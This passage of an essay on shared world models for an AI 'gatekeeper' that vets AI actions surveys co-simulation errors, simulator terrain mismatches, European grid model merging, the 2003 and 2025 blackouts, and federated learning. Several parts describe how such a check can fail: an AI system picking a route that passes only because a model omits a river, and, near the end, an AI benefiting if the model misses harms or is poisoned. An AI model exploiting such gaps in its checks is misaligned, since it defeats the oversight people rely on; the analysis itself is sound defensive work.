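Real systems usually have friction or other damping, which can absorb the false energy if the step is short enough. *Dynamic Co-Simulation Methods for Combined Transmission-Distribution System and Integration Time Step Impact* (2018) analyses equations for a high-voltage grid connected to a local one. With a step of 0.1, the co-simulation closely matches the true solution, and with a step of 1 it takes longer to settle. The paper also gives a general stability test, which uses the matrix that takes the system from one exchange to the next. If the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude, disturbances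 shrink over repeated exchanges and the co-simulation is stable. In the spring example this magnitude is √(1 + H²), which is always above 1.

False instability would make a gatekeeper refuse safe actions. Other ways of connecting the models can produce the opposite error. Suppose the two halves of the spring example repeat each step until each uses the other's value from the end of the step. Each exchange then divides the energy by 1 + H² instead of multiplying it by that factor. With a step of 0.2, about 86% of the energy disappears within 10 units of time. A gatekeeper using this method could conclude that a system settles down when it keeps oscillating.

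Running the check again with half the step is a simple precaution, because an effect that shrinks with the step probably comes from the connection between the simulations. Better estimates of the inputs also help. In the spring example, extending each input along a straight line makes the errors at steps of 0.05 and 0.025 too small to see on a plot. But *Distributed Co-Simulation of Maritime Systems and Operations* (2017) warns that a good step may be very hard to find for nonlinear systems. Changing the step during a run can also cause errors, which *Co-simulation errors due to step size changes* (2025) examines.

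### When data flows but the models disagree

Linked models can exchange data perfectly and still give a meaningless answer. *HLA and Beyond* (Dahmann, Salisbury et al., 1999) therefore distinguishes two kinds of interoperability. *Technical interoperability* means that the simulations can connect and exchange data in the agreed format. *Substantive interoperability* means that their combined behaviour makes sense for the federation's purpose. Engineers can establish technical interoperability by running the federation, but substantive interoperability depends on the question they want it to answer.

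In one of their examples, an aircraft in one simulation attacks a missile site in another. The aircraft flies at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute, and the site's simulation searches for targets once a minute. Suppose the site can detect aircraft up to six miles away. If the aircraft is seven miles away at one search, it will be a mile past the site by the next and may already have destroyed it. The site can miss its chance to respond even if every message arrives correctly and in order. It would need to search at least every 45 seconds to be sure of detecting the aircraft before it arrived.

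The models can also differ in what they leave out. Some simulated commanders decide with perfect knowledge of the battlefield, while others have only what their own side has observed. Some simulations include command posts that no attack can damage. A federation that combines these models may favour one side for reasons unrelated to its tactics.

The shared vocabulary does not reveal these problems. HLA requires each member to document the data it can exchange, but not internal details such as how often the missile site searches. Dahmann, Salisbury and colleagues wrote that learning such details typically required talking to someone who knew the simulation. This is a serious difficulty for federated world models whose owners want to keep the contents private. An interface contract could specify how often the site searches, but only if someone had realised it mattered.

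In *Tutorial on the Engineering Principles of Combat Modeling and Distributed Simulation*, Tolk (2016) reaches a similar conclusion using the term *composability*, which he defines as a consistent representation of truth in all participating systems. Engineers can add data exchange to a finished simulation, but Tolk argues that they cannot add composability, which often requires significant changes to the simulations themselves.

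*HLA and Beyond* describes several less ambitious remedies. A person can translate between two simulations, for example by turning a general order into instructions for individual units. The organisers can add a server that calculates one effect for all the simulations, such as how terrain and weather disrupt radio messages. If neither is practical, they can narrow the federation's purpose to questions on which the members agree well enough. For a gatekeeper, this would mean refusing to approve actions outside those limits.

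### Fair fights and common terrain

Military trainers call a contest between simulators a *fair fight* if its outcome depends much more on what the participants do than on differences between the simulators. Mismatched terrain is a common cause of unfairness. Two tank simulators might model the same valley, but with a ridge that is a metre higher in one than in the other. The crew whose simulator has the lower ridge can see and shoot at its opponents, who see only a hillside.

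In the mid-1990s, Purdy and Goldiez measured how large a mismatch between simulators has to be to matter (*Interoperability Issues Associated with the Use of Dissimilar Simulators*). In their first experiment, observers approached a target that stood slightly above or below its correct height. Changing the height by as little as half a metre could triple the range at which they detected that the ground partly hid the target, from 400 to 1,200 metres.

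Eight people then did a gunnery exercise between two simulators whose terrain heights differed by a constant amount of up to three metres. When the error placed the target at least a metre too low, the ratio of hits to misses changed significantly at both short and long range. Purdy and Goldiez suggested that the effect might depend on how much of the target the ground hid, which was about 30% at that point. They advised against generalising yet, because real terrain databases rarely differ by a constant amount.

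An obvious remedy is to give everyone the same terrain data. The organisers of Operation Blended Warrior, an annual American demonstration of linked simulators, tried this in 2017 by putting the data in one online repository. The year before, several organisations had supplied terrain data, and the same source data sometimes reached participants by different routes and with different edits.

*Operation Blended Warrior 2017 Terrain Database Interoperability Lessons Learned* (Woodman, Kehr and colleagues, 2018) reports that the repository made data easier to find and manage but did not eliminate the mismatches. Buildings floated, roads had gaps, vehicles drove through trees, and simulated people stood ankle-deep in a ship's steel deck. Some faults came from settings in the version of the terrain made for one simulator, and others from differences in graphics systems. Some participants had also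 built their own terrain from different data. The paper does not count the mismatches in either year, so it cannot show how much the repository reduced them.

Many of these faults affect only appearance. A floating building may not affect a battle, but a building that is solid in one simulator and missing from another can determine who escapes. In *Can current synthetic environment technologies solve all correlation issues?*, Gerretsen, oude Egbrink and Lemmers (2021) consider it practically impossible to make terrain identical across simulators. An infantry simulator may need building interiors in a small area, while a flight simulator has to display a much larger area at high speed. They recommend making the terrain similar enough for participants to make the right decisions, and having an expert judge which mismatches would affect the mission.

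They would also move more work to central terrain and weather servers. A server could turn a building's outline into a three-dimensional model once, and every simulator would use the result. If a bomb destroyed a bridge during the exercise, the server would update the bridge in every simulator. The tank and aircraft models could stay with their owners. A gatekeeper could divide its world model in a similar way, with a common source for weather and roads and a separate model of each hospital. European grid operators go further and merge their network models into one. Gerretsen and colleagues expect older simulators to remain in use for the foreseeable future, so central servers will not solve the whole problem soon.

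Terrain that is similar enough across simulations for a training mission may still differ too much for checking an AI system. An expert can look for mismatches along a convoy's planned route, but an AI system searching for a route that passes the check may settle on one that passes only because a model left out a river. The gatekeeper can reduce this risk by testing the route in every model that covers the area and refusing it if a vehicle can get through in some models but not in others.

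## Merging European grid operators' models for safety checks

Every evening, Europe's transmission system operators, the companies that run its high-voltage grids, combine forecasts of their own networks into one model and use it to test the next day's plans. Each operator is usually responsible for one country or part of one. The operators of continental Europe began this daily exchange about two decades ago, so there is a long record of how a merged model works when its parts have different owners.

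### Why one operator's model is not enough

Electricity spreads over every path between a power station and its customers, regardless of the contract. Suppose country A sells 1,000 MW to country B, and 30% of that power flows through country C. Two parallel lines in C can carry 1,000 MW each, and each already carries 450 MW.

| | Both lines work | One line fails |
|---|---|---|
| Without the sale | 450 MW on each line | 900 MW on the remaining line |
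| With the sale | 600 MW on each line | 1,200 MW on the remaining line |

Grid operators plan so that the network stays within its limits even after a component fails. The sale breaks this rule, although nothing is overloaded while both lines work. A and B cannot find the problem in their models, which do not contain C's lines, and C cannot find it in its model without the details of the sale. In a merged model, the verifier can follow the power from A through C to B.

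### From forty forecasts to one model

Regional coordination centres merge the grid operators' models. Baltic RCC, the centre for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, describes the task as combining around 40 individual models into one that covers the whole European transmission network. Each individual model is an operator's detailed forecast of its own grid at a particular time.

Grid operators deliver their models by 18:00 each evening, according to the joint report on 2025 by Coreso and TSCNET (2026), the two centres for central Europe. The centres check whether the models are plausible and then merge them, which requires a common list of the points where the networks connect.

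The operators' forecasts of trade also have to match. If A expects to export 900 MW while its only two neighbours expect to import 500 MW and 300 MW from it, 100 MW has no destination. The operators therefore need a common set of figures for each area's exports minus its imports, which must add up to zero. The merging software scales generation or demand in each model to match these figures. This step can fail even when every model is valid by itself. In 2024, Nordic operators did not all use the same reference figures, so more than 10% of the periods in a month had an invalid or substituted merged model.

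When an operator's model is missing or faulty, the centre can use an earlier one from the same operator. The merge can then go ahead, but the older model may show a line in service that engineers have since switched off for repair. In the newer of Europe's two merging systems, the centres could not include operators who had published nothing for more than two weeks, so the merged model lacked those operators' grids.

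The centres then calculate the flow on each line, first with everything working and then with each component out of service in turn. If a failure would cause an overload, they look for a remedy, such as changing the output of some power stations. The operators discuss the results in a conference call at 21:00 and can ask for another run if a remedy is no longer available or a line has unexpectedly failed. The process usually ends by 22:00. The next day, the centres repeat the calculation every hour for the remaining hours, using any new forecasts.

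A related process, which calculates how much power countries may trade, fills gaps more cautiously. If the calculation fails for an hour or two, the centres allow only the combinations of trades that were acceptable both before and after the gap. For longer failures, they use default limits based on capacity allocated long in advance. In 2025, the main central European day-ahead calculation needed these substitutes in 0.27% of periods. An AI gatekeeper could likewise respond to a missing prediction by allowing only actions it has already found safe under similar conditions.

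### The operators' final say

The centres use the merged model to propose remedies, but they have no authority to run any operator's grid. The operators accept or refuse the remedies and remain legally responsible for keeping the system secure.

At Italy's northern borders in 2025, local operators used their discretion to reduce the next-day trading capacity calculated by the centres in 80.7% of periods. The true share may be lower, because the software recorded some confirmations of an existing value as reductions. But Coreso and TSCNET also describe real disagreement over a rule that raised very low calculated capacities to a minimum. Operators often judged that this minimum did not reflect the actual risks on their networks.

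This is some evidence for keeping a local check after the central one. Lowering a trading limit is normally the cautious choice, but refusing a remedy may not be. If C's line will overload unless a power station in A reduces its output, a refusal by A leaves C in danger. Under the centres' planned successor to the evening check, every operator affected by a remedy would be asked to assess it before agreeing. Someone would still have to make sure the operators agree on one remedy in time.

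### What happened when manual repairs stopped

Europe is moving from an older data format with few ways to describe modern equipment to one that can represent complex devices in more detail. The older format supports the evening check, and in 2025 the central European centres produced merged models and failure tests for every period. The newer format is supposed to provide one pan-European model for many kinds of analysis, but its record is much worse.

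ACER, the EU's energy regulation agency, reviewed the centres in *Regional Coordination Centres' (RCC) reporting obligations in 2024* (2025). It found that the merging process was not very robust and that individual models were often late, missing or of poor quality. The centres for central and south-western Europe did not use the newer merged models in their regional operations, except to calculate trading capacity in the south-west, because the quality was too low. The Nordic centre had more success and has based its day-ahead capacity calculation on its own merged models since October 2024.

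Coreso and TSCNET reported these results for 2025 in the newer format. The ranges cover the two centres and, in the top row, both planning periods.

| Planning period | Merged models published on time | Operators' models included in them |
|---|---|---|
| Two days ahead and one day ahead | 11–33% | 9–30% |
| During the day | 44–56% | 37–46% |

The two centres used the same software and procedures. Their results differ because five European centres take turns doing the work, and a centre whose turn came later in the year benefited from more of the improvements.

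The figures are also low because the centres stopped repairing data by hand. Coreso and TSCNET staff intervened to make the merge succeed until September 2024, and the last European centre stopped doing so in May 2025. The earlier rates were higher partly because staff were good at fixing bad inputs. For the 2026 annual forecast, where the centres still allowed manual work and ignored the deadline, they included 34 of the 35 available models for one winter scenario.

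Performance improved considerably during 2025 as engineers fixed faults in the operators' data and in the merging software. By December, the centres had reached their target of publishing 80% of day-ahead models on time. However, a merged model counts as published even if some countries are missing from it. A gatekeeper would need to know which ones, since a plan that is safe in the incomplete model may overload a line in a missing country.

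Some faults appear only in the merge. Coreso and TSCNET found that models which had passed validation could not always join the others, and that no single cause explained this. Better checks at each operator would therefore not solve the whole problem. Different centres also use different merging software, so ACER wants them to ensure that their tools give consistent and interchangeable results. (Two centres build each pan-European model in parallel, so that one is available if the other fails.)

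A richer common language has so far been harder to use than a limited one. ARIA's plan to connect many kinds of model through a shared mathematical language could meet similar problems, although the grid operators' difficulties lie largely in data and organisation. Improvements can also take far longer than planned. In central Europe, a 2020 decision scheduled a more automated and coordinated security check for mid-2025. ACER expected it in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, and by early 2026 the centres had paused the software programme and were reconsidering the timetable.

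### The missing line in 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force explained in its 2004 final report how a regional coordinator had lost track of the grid's condition that afternoon.

The coordinator, MISO, monitored the networks of several Midwestern utilities. Every five minutes, its software estimated the grid's state by comparing measurements with a model of the network. Another program then tested what would happen if a component failed.

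At 14:02, the Stuart–Atlanta high-voltage line in southern Ohio went out of service. The line was in the area of a neighbouring coordinator, PJM, and nobody had linked its status to MISO's software, so MISO's model still showed it in service while the measurements reflected the outage. The software could not find a state of the grid that fitted both the model and the measurements.

MISO's staff did not notice the problem at once, because an analyst had switched off the automatic runs to fix a similar problem with another line and had forgotten to switch them back on. They discovered at about 14:40 that the runs were off, but the software still failed. At 15:09, an operator wrongly told the engineer that the Stuart–Atlanta line was working. MISO telephoned PJM about twenty minutes later and learned that it was out of service. The failure tests produced results again at 15:41, and the automatic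 runs were working by 16:04, about two minutes before the uncontrolled cascade began.

The missing status did not start the blackout. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had lost its alarm system, and several of its lines had failed after touching overgrown trees. MISO should have been able to warn FirstEnergy that its grid could no longer withstand another failure, but it had no working analysis for most of the crucial period.

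A model's boundary therefore has to follow physical effects as well as areas of responsibility. PJM was responsible for the Stuart–Atlanta line, but MISO could not analyse its own area without knowing whether the line was in service. An interface contract could have required PJM to report the line's status to MISO automatically.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the network of European transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts and published its conclusions in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The panel attributed the blackout to several interacting problems, mainly in voltage control, that a check of line loads can miss. It did not list an error in the common grid model among the main causes.

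Voltage depends partly on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lines absorb reactive power when they carry a lot of current, which lowers the voltage, and can produce it when they are lightly loaded, which raises the voltage.

In the half hour before the 2025 Iberian blackout, power and voltage on the grid oscillated twice, for a few minutes each time. According to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), the Spanish operator responded by reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some reactors (devices that absorb reactive power). These measures damped the oscillations, as intended, but the extra lines and lower exports also reduced the load on other lines, so voltages rose.

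According to the panel, the measures followed a protocol agreed with the French operator, and the voltages at first stayed within the permitted range. Spain's upper limit was very close to the voltage at which power stations could disconnect to protect their equipment. Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output and did not respond when the voltage rose. Staff had to reconnect the reactors by hand and ran out of time.

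Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, three groups of disconnections removed about 2,000 MW of generation in south-western Spain. Each loss reduced the flow on the lines and the amount of reactive power that generators absorbed, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. The rest of the European grid suffered no significant disturbance.

A check that considered only the oscillations would have approved the operator's measures. To find the danger, it would also have needed to model voltage, the limited response of renewable plants and the settings at which generators disconnect. Many of those settings differed from the official requirements or did not suit the system, so a model built from the requirements would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The central European centres' evening check assesses the grid in a steady state, so it leaves out oscillations. For the centres'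 separate task of planning maintenance outages, ACER has recommended considering voltage limits as well as the maximum current on each line.

Plans had also changed since the previous day, because a power station meant to help control voltage became unavailable the night before and its replacement did not connect in time. EPRI, an electricity research institute, stresses that simulations of the next day's voltages depend on accurate models and timely reassessment.

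The panel recommended better modelling and monitoring of oscillations. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the investigation, also calls for power system companies to coordinate more closely and share more data. Merging the transmission operators' models would meet only part of that need, because much of the missing information concerned generators and local networks. Some of the generation that disconnected came from units smaller than 1 MW, including household solar panels.

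### What an AI gatekeeper could copy

One advantage grid operators have that most AI gatekeepers would lack is that the well-understood physics of power flow helps expose mistakes in their models. MISO's software failed because the measurements could not fit a network that included the out-of-service line. If a hospital's model contains an outdated staffing rota, physical laws won't reveal the error, and a gatekeeper may get a confident but wrong answer.

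There are also only about 40 grid operators, and regulators can require them to take part. Even so, these operators, who are experienced and share standards, have struggled for years to deliver compatible models on time. A gatekeeper that depended on thousands of firms would probably have many more missing or outdated models, and fewer specialists for each model.

Finally, most plans are available the evening before, which gives the centres about four hours to merge the models and negotiate remedies. An AI agent may propose an action that needs an answer within seconds. The calculation of trading capacity offers a partial solution, because the centres do the difficult modelling in advance and publish simple limits. For each critical line, a set of proposed trades has to satisfy:

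sum of (share of each trade that flows over the line × size of the trade) ≤ spare capacity on the line

In the example of countries A, B and C, the remaining line has 100 MW to spare after a failure, and 30% of the sale would flow over it. A 300 MW sale would use 90 MW and pass, while a 400 MW sale would use 120 MW and fail. Checking this doesn't require running the full model again. A single market calculation considers all the trades together, unlike the two companies' separate checks on their shared power line.

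AI gatekeepers could use such limits for electricity, network traffic or hospital beds, with a register of allowances like the one those companies needed. The limits would be reliable only near the conditions the model calculated them for. They can also reflect political choices. EU law sets a target of making 70% of a line's capacity available for trade between countries, so the centres sometimes raise the calculated limits, assuming that operators will have remedies for any overload. A gatekeeper that adopted such a limit would rely on those remedies as well as on the model.

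## Learning a shared model from many parties' experience

Grid operators can build much of their models from known physics. In many other fields, the best guide to what an action will do is a record of what it did before. A clinic has records of its patients and a shop has records of its orders, but each set of records covers only some of the situations that matter. A model that learns from everyone's records should have fewer coverage gaps, but building one is difficult because the records are often private.

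*Federated learning* trains one shared model while the records stay with their owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), so that a keyboard could learn to predict the next word without anyone uploading their messages.

### Federated averaging

Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats four steps.

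1. A server sends the current model to some or all of the parties, called clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own records.
3. Each client sends back the model's new parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but none of the records.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to clients with more records, and starts the next round with the result.

If client k has n_k of the n records and its training produces parameters w_k, the server calculates:

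new w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

Averaging two neural networks works better when they start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on different examples. The averaged network performed poorly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it made smaller errors on the full set of examples than either network did. In federated averaging, every client in a round starts from the same model.

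Training takes longer when the clients' data differ. One digit-recognition network reached 99% accuracy in 18 rounds when the examples were shuffled evenly among 100 clients, but it took 173 rounds with the same settings when most clients had examples of only two digits.

Federated learning produces a central model. The server's operator keeps the authoritative version and chooses which clients take part, while the clients control only their data. Even that control is incomplete, because the updates they send to the server can reveal what they trained on. In a simple model based on word counts, an update can show exactly which words a person typed. A dishonest client could also send a poisoned update, designed to corrupt the shared model.

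### When the average is wrong for one party

Suppose two water companies train a model with a single parameter, w, which is the change in a channel's water level (in centimetres) after an AI system opens a gate. At company A the gate lets water in, and 900 records show a change of +1. At company B the gate lets water out, and 100 records show a change of −1. The server calculates:

w = 0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8

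This model predicts the right direction in 900 of the 1,000 records, so it would look 90% accurate in a test on all the records, even though it is wrong about every record at company B. If B's gatekeeper has to keep the water above a pump's intake, it will approve opening the gate because it expects the level to rise, but the level will fall. More rounds of training won't help, since each company pulls the model back towards its own value and the average stays at +0.8. Giving the companies equal weight would make the estimate zero, which is wrong for both.

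Collecting all 1,000 records in one place would not help either, because their average is also +0.8. The model needs a variable for whether the gate fills or drains the channel, so that it can predict both effects correctly wherever the records are stored.

When nobody knows which variable is missing, *personalised* federated learning lets each party adapt the shared model. The simplest method is fine-tuning, in which a party trains the finished model a little more on its own records. Another, called Ditto, gives each party its own model but penalises it for moving away from the shared one. *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as an adjustable trade-off between global consistency and local fit. In a simple version, company B chooses the w that minimises:

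(w + 1)² + λ × (w − 0.8)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the best choice is w = (0.8λ − 1) / (1 + λ).

| Penalty (λ) | Company B's prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | +0.2 |

Above 1.25, the prediction has the wrong sign again. A strong pull towards the others can hide a real difference, as with partial pooling in the Gaia Network.

Parties can also share only part of a neural network. In FedRep, they jointly train the layers that extract features from the data, and each party trains its own final layers. However, a party can adapt a model only to what its records contain. For example, a third water company that has never opened such a gate has no evidence that the shared prediction is wrong for it.

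### One model for each group

Clustered federated learning keeps several shared models, each for a group of similar parties. *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (Ghosh, Yin and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the server sends every model to every participating client. Each client picks the model that best fits its own records, trains it and returns it. The server then averages together only the models from clients that chose the same one.

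If the server starts with predictions of +0.5 and −0.5 for the water gate, A chooses the first and B the second, and training moves them to +1 and −1. If it starts with +3 and +4 instead, both companies find +3 less wrong, so both train that model and it settles at +0.8. Neither company ever chooses the other model, and B's prediction stays wrong. The guarantees that Ghosh and colleagues prove therefore require good starting values. In practice, they try several random starts.

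They tested the method on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with one rotation per client. When each client had 50 images, accuracy was 63% for models trained alone, 87% for one shared model and 94% for the clustered models. With 200 images each, the figures were 80%, 90% and 95%. These groups were unusually clear, and Ghosh and colleagues note that several other methods beat a similar clustering algorithm on a dataset without such clear groups.

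An average over all clients can also hide the fact that sharing harms some of them. *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) therefore counts how many clients do worse than they would alone, an effect called *negative transfer*. On three versions of an image-recognition test, combining all clients' models in a global ensemble harmed 87% to 98% of clients. The paper's method, which selects models for each client, harmed at most 3.3%.

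Clustering assigns a whole party to a group, but two shops may have the same refund rules and different delivery rules. A gatekeeper must determine whether a given prediction holds for a given party.

### How FedWorld labels rules

*FedWorld* (Hou, 2026) proposes that AI agents share rules about what actions do, along with the *scope* of each rule, meaning the set of clients for which it holds. In one example, a customer cancels an order after the shop has shipped it. Some shops give a refund and others give store credit, so an agent that learned the rule from one kind of shop will predict the wrong result at the other.

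Each client turns its detailed records into general rules. Each rule uses a common vocabulary to describe the situation, the action, any conditions and exceptions, and the effect. Customers' names and order numbers stay with the client. The server then compares rules from different clients and classifies them as matching, compatible, conflicting, or unclearly related.

Next, the server works out each rule's scope by counting the *eligible* clients, those where the situation can arise. A rule counts as shared if at least three clients support it, they make up at least 60% of eligible clients, and no more than 10% of eligible clients contradict it. The server uses the same kind of evidence within groups of clients to find cluster-specific rules. A rule that only its source supports is private, and one that fits none of these labels is unresolved.

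Suppose ten shops allow customers to cancel shipped orders.

| Shops whose records show a refund | Shops whose records show store credit | Shops without records | Label for the refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | Shared |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | Cluster-specific if the shops form suitable groups, otherwise unresolved |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | Private |

FedWorld counts clients, so a shop with 900 records cannot outvote several smaller ones. It uses the number of individual observations only later, when it ranks the rules a client may use.

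When an agent needs a prediction, it uses its own client's rule if there is a reliable one. Otherwise it looks for a rule from elsewhere whose scope includes that client. If it finds none, it uses a less certain local prediction, or abstains if there isn't one. In the first row of the table, the shop that gives store credit keeps its own correct rule even though the refund rule is shared. But the shop without records would receive the refund rule, which may be wrong for it.

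### FedWorld's results

Hou built the clients from two existing benchmarks. Eleven came from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, with six retail and five airline policies. Twelve came from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, where the effect of heating or moving an object can depend on its state and location. The test measured how often each method predicted the exact effect.

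FedWorld's main rivals were local knowledge alone, indiscriminate pooling of every client's general rules, and a central pool that searched all clients' detailed records.

| Test | Local knowledge | Indiscriminate pooling | Central pool | FedWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: gaps in local knowledge | 0.712 | 0.794 | 0.807 | 0.836 |
| τ-bench: majority right for the client | 0.731 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
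| τ-bench: majority wrong for the client | 0.694 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.722 |
| ALFWorld: gaps in local knowledge | 0.574 | 0.724 | 0.744 | 0.786 |
| ALFWorld: majority right for the client | 0.704 | 0.906 | 0.914 | 0.922 |
| ALFWorld: majority wrong for the client | 0.653 | 0.431 | 0.458 | 0.681 |

Sharing experience clearly improved coverage. Where local knowledge had gaps, FedWorld outperformed it by 12.4 percentage points in τ-bench and 21.2 in ALFWorld. Indiscriminate pooling achieved about 66% of that gain in τ-bench and 71% in ALFWorld, so most of the improvement came simply from having other clients' experience.

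Scope mattered most where the majority was wrong for the client. In those tests, indiscriminate pooling scored 13.8 points lower than local knowledge in τ-bench and 22.2 points lower in ALFWorld, while FedWorld scored 2.8 points higher than local knowledge in both. This small lead is weak evidence because FedWorld may have got only two more cases right in τ-bench and four more in ALFWorld. The scores suggest these counts because they are all close to multiples of 1/72 in τ-bench and 1/144 in ALFWorld.

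Withholding doubtful rules slightly lowers the score when the majority is right. In τ-bench, the full FedWorld method scored 0.924 in that situation, while a version that compared rules but ignored their scope scored 0.932. When the majority was wrong, the full method scored 0.722 and the other version 0.611. If all mistakes are equally bad, the full method does better once the majority is wrong in about 7% of such cases in τ-bench, or about 3% in ALFWorld.

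Better predictions also helped agents complete more tasks. With the same controller, agents using FedWorld completed 62.4% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 51.2% using local knowledge and 54.8% using indiscriminate pooling. In ALFWorld, the figures were 59.3%, 44.7% and 48.6%.

### Scope labels or decentralisation?

The central pool had more detailed information than FedWorld but did worse on every test in the table. It had no scope labels to record where each rule holds, so it could retrieve an accurate record from one shop and apply it to another with a different policy. Hou did not test a central pool with these labels, so the results don't show that federated models are better than central ones in general.

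Such a pool could probably use FedWorld's method, since FedWorld's server already infers the scopes centrally. The pool could also give priority to a client's own records. FedWorld adds this priority and the scope labels at the same step, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The study is therefore better evidence for recording scope than for decentralisation. FedWorld's separate advantage is that the detailed records stay with the clients.

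The tests are also simpler than what a gatekeeper would face. Hou constructed the clients from policies and household profiles, so no real firm had to agree on a vocabulary or describe its own exceptions. The method assumes that the same action in the same fully described situation always has the same effect. It doesn't yet handle hidden information, actions that take a long time, or chance. For example, if one delivery in twenty is late by chance, a late delivery isn't evidence that a shop follows a different rule.

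FedWorld could also suppress warnings about rare harms. Suppose one hospital discovers that a command to an infusion pump sometimes deletes the dose limit. Since no other hospital has seen this happen, FedWorld would label the rule private and withhold it from the others, even if they all use the same pump. This caution makes more sense for rules that would make an agent more confident. A gatekeeper could require broad support before relying on a rule to approve an action, but ask for human review after even one credible report of harm.

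The accuracy scores also understate the value of abstaining, because they count an abstention as a wrong prediction, whereas a gatekeeper can treat it as a refusal.

### Evidence from real hospitals and clinics

Medical researchers have measured the effect of adapting a model to each site separately from the effect of where the data is kept. For *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the records of 22,234 people with HIV from six sites in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras and Mexico. They trained models at each site alone, on pooled records, and by federated learning. They also fine-tuned copies of the pooled and federated models for each site.

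The table gives the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who later has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The federated figures are for FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalizes differences between each site's copy and the shared model.

| Outcome | Each site alone | Federated | Federated, then fine-tuned | Pooled | Pooled, then fine-tuned |
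|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 1 year | 0.747 | 0.754 | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Death within 3 years | 0.736 | 0.737 | 0.744 | 0.743 | 0.747 |
| AIDS-related cancer within 1 year | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Tuberculosis within 1 year | 0.765 | 0.776 | 0.784 | 0.779 | 0.777 |

After fine-tuning, the federated and pooled models differed by at most 0.007, and neither was consistently ahead. The location of the records made little difference to accuracy here, which fits the view that FedWorld's advantage came from its treatment of scope. The result is still a strong argument for federated learning at institutions that are not allowed to share patient records, because they can get nearly all the benefit of pooling.

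The benefit varied by site. Haiti's site had 13,456 patients, more than all the others combined, and gained almost nothing. Its epidemic and its methods of collecting data also differ from those elsewhere. To test the effect of such differences, Jackson and colleagues divided Brazil's patients into increasingly dissimilar groups. The federated models became less accurate, and when the groups were very different, training a separate model for each group could work better. Federated learning also could not supply data that the sites had not recorded. Haiti and both Honduran sites did not routinely collect data on cancer, so the cancer models used only the other three sites.

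Clinics that record different things can still train parts of a model together. *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* (Trottet, Doenz and colleagues, 2026) uses records of sick children in Tanzania and Rwanda. The model has a small module for each measurement or symptom and another for each diagnosis. A clinic trains only the modules it has data for, and the server averages each module across the clinics that trained it.

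At the 30 clinics that supplied training data, the modular model matched a similar model trained on pooled records, and at 18 other clinics it did better than the pooled one. Trottet and colleagues suggest that pooling may have fitted the model too closely to the larger clinics, whereas their server gave every clinic equal weight. If so, a central maintainer could perhaps get some of the same benefit by reweighting the pooled records. An ordinary federated network failed when clinics recorded different diagnoses, because they pulled its common parameters in conflicting directions. The modular network stayed stable. (The diagnoses came from a decision-support algorithm that the clinics used, so the results do not show how well either model would match an independent doctor.)

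*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated and local training at 21 Brazilian hospitals but did not include a pooled model. At the smallest hospital (86 patients), one federated method raised the same measure of accuracy by 0.37. At another, a federated neural network lowered it by 0.09. For most hospitals, the difference was too uncertain to tell whether federated learning had helped. Wichmann and colleagues recommend checking a shared model locally before relying on it.

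These medical models predict what will happen to a patient, but a gatekeeper must predict how an AI system's action would change the outcome. Work on models that predict this has begun. *Understanding Trajectory Heterogeneity in Federated World Model Learning* (2026) tests how well existing federated algorithms learn world models from patients' records over time, and calls for methods that account for which clients participate and when their data are available.

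The value of sharing also falls as a party's own experience grows. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) measured this on web tasks, using AI agents that share memories between users. As users' own relevant experience increased, the advantage of shared memory over local memory fell from 4.10 percentage points to 1.30 and then to −0.13. Some agents also applied other users' preferences to the current user, even though the system reserved most of its preference space for the current user's own. A federated gatekeeper should therefore keep facts about what actions do separate from each party's view of which effects are acceptable.

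The parties with the most experience may thus have the least reason to contribute it. A large hospital could spend money preparing its records and get back a model slightly worse than its own. If it stayed out, though, small clinics would lose a useful source of evidence. The organisers of a shared model may have to pay such parties or require them to take part, and let them keep using their own models where those predict better.

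## Corrupting the model on which the check depends

Parties that are paid or required to contribute to a shared model may still contribute dishonestly. A firm may understate a danger to get an action approved, and a competitor may exaggerate one to get it blocked. Outsiders can plant false records. The AI system being checked may also do better at its task if the model misses some harms.

Central and federated arrangements have much the same weak points, but the consequences differ.

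| Weak point | Central model | Federated models |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned records can affect every check | Poisoned records affect one party's model, unless the parties pool what they learn |
| Right to update the model | One maintainer to protect | Many maintainers, some with weak security |
| Parties' reports | The maintainer can weigh them against other evidence | A report may settle part of a check by itself |
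| Combining rule | The maintainer sets the weights on rival theories | Whoever sets the rule can silence a party |
| Verifier | A flaw affects every check | The same, if all the parties share one verifier |

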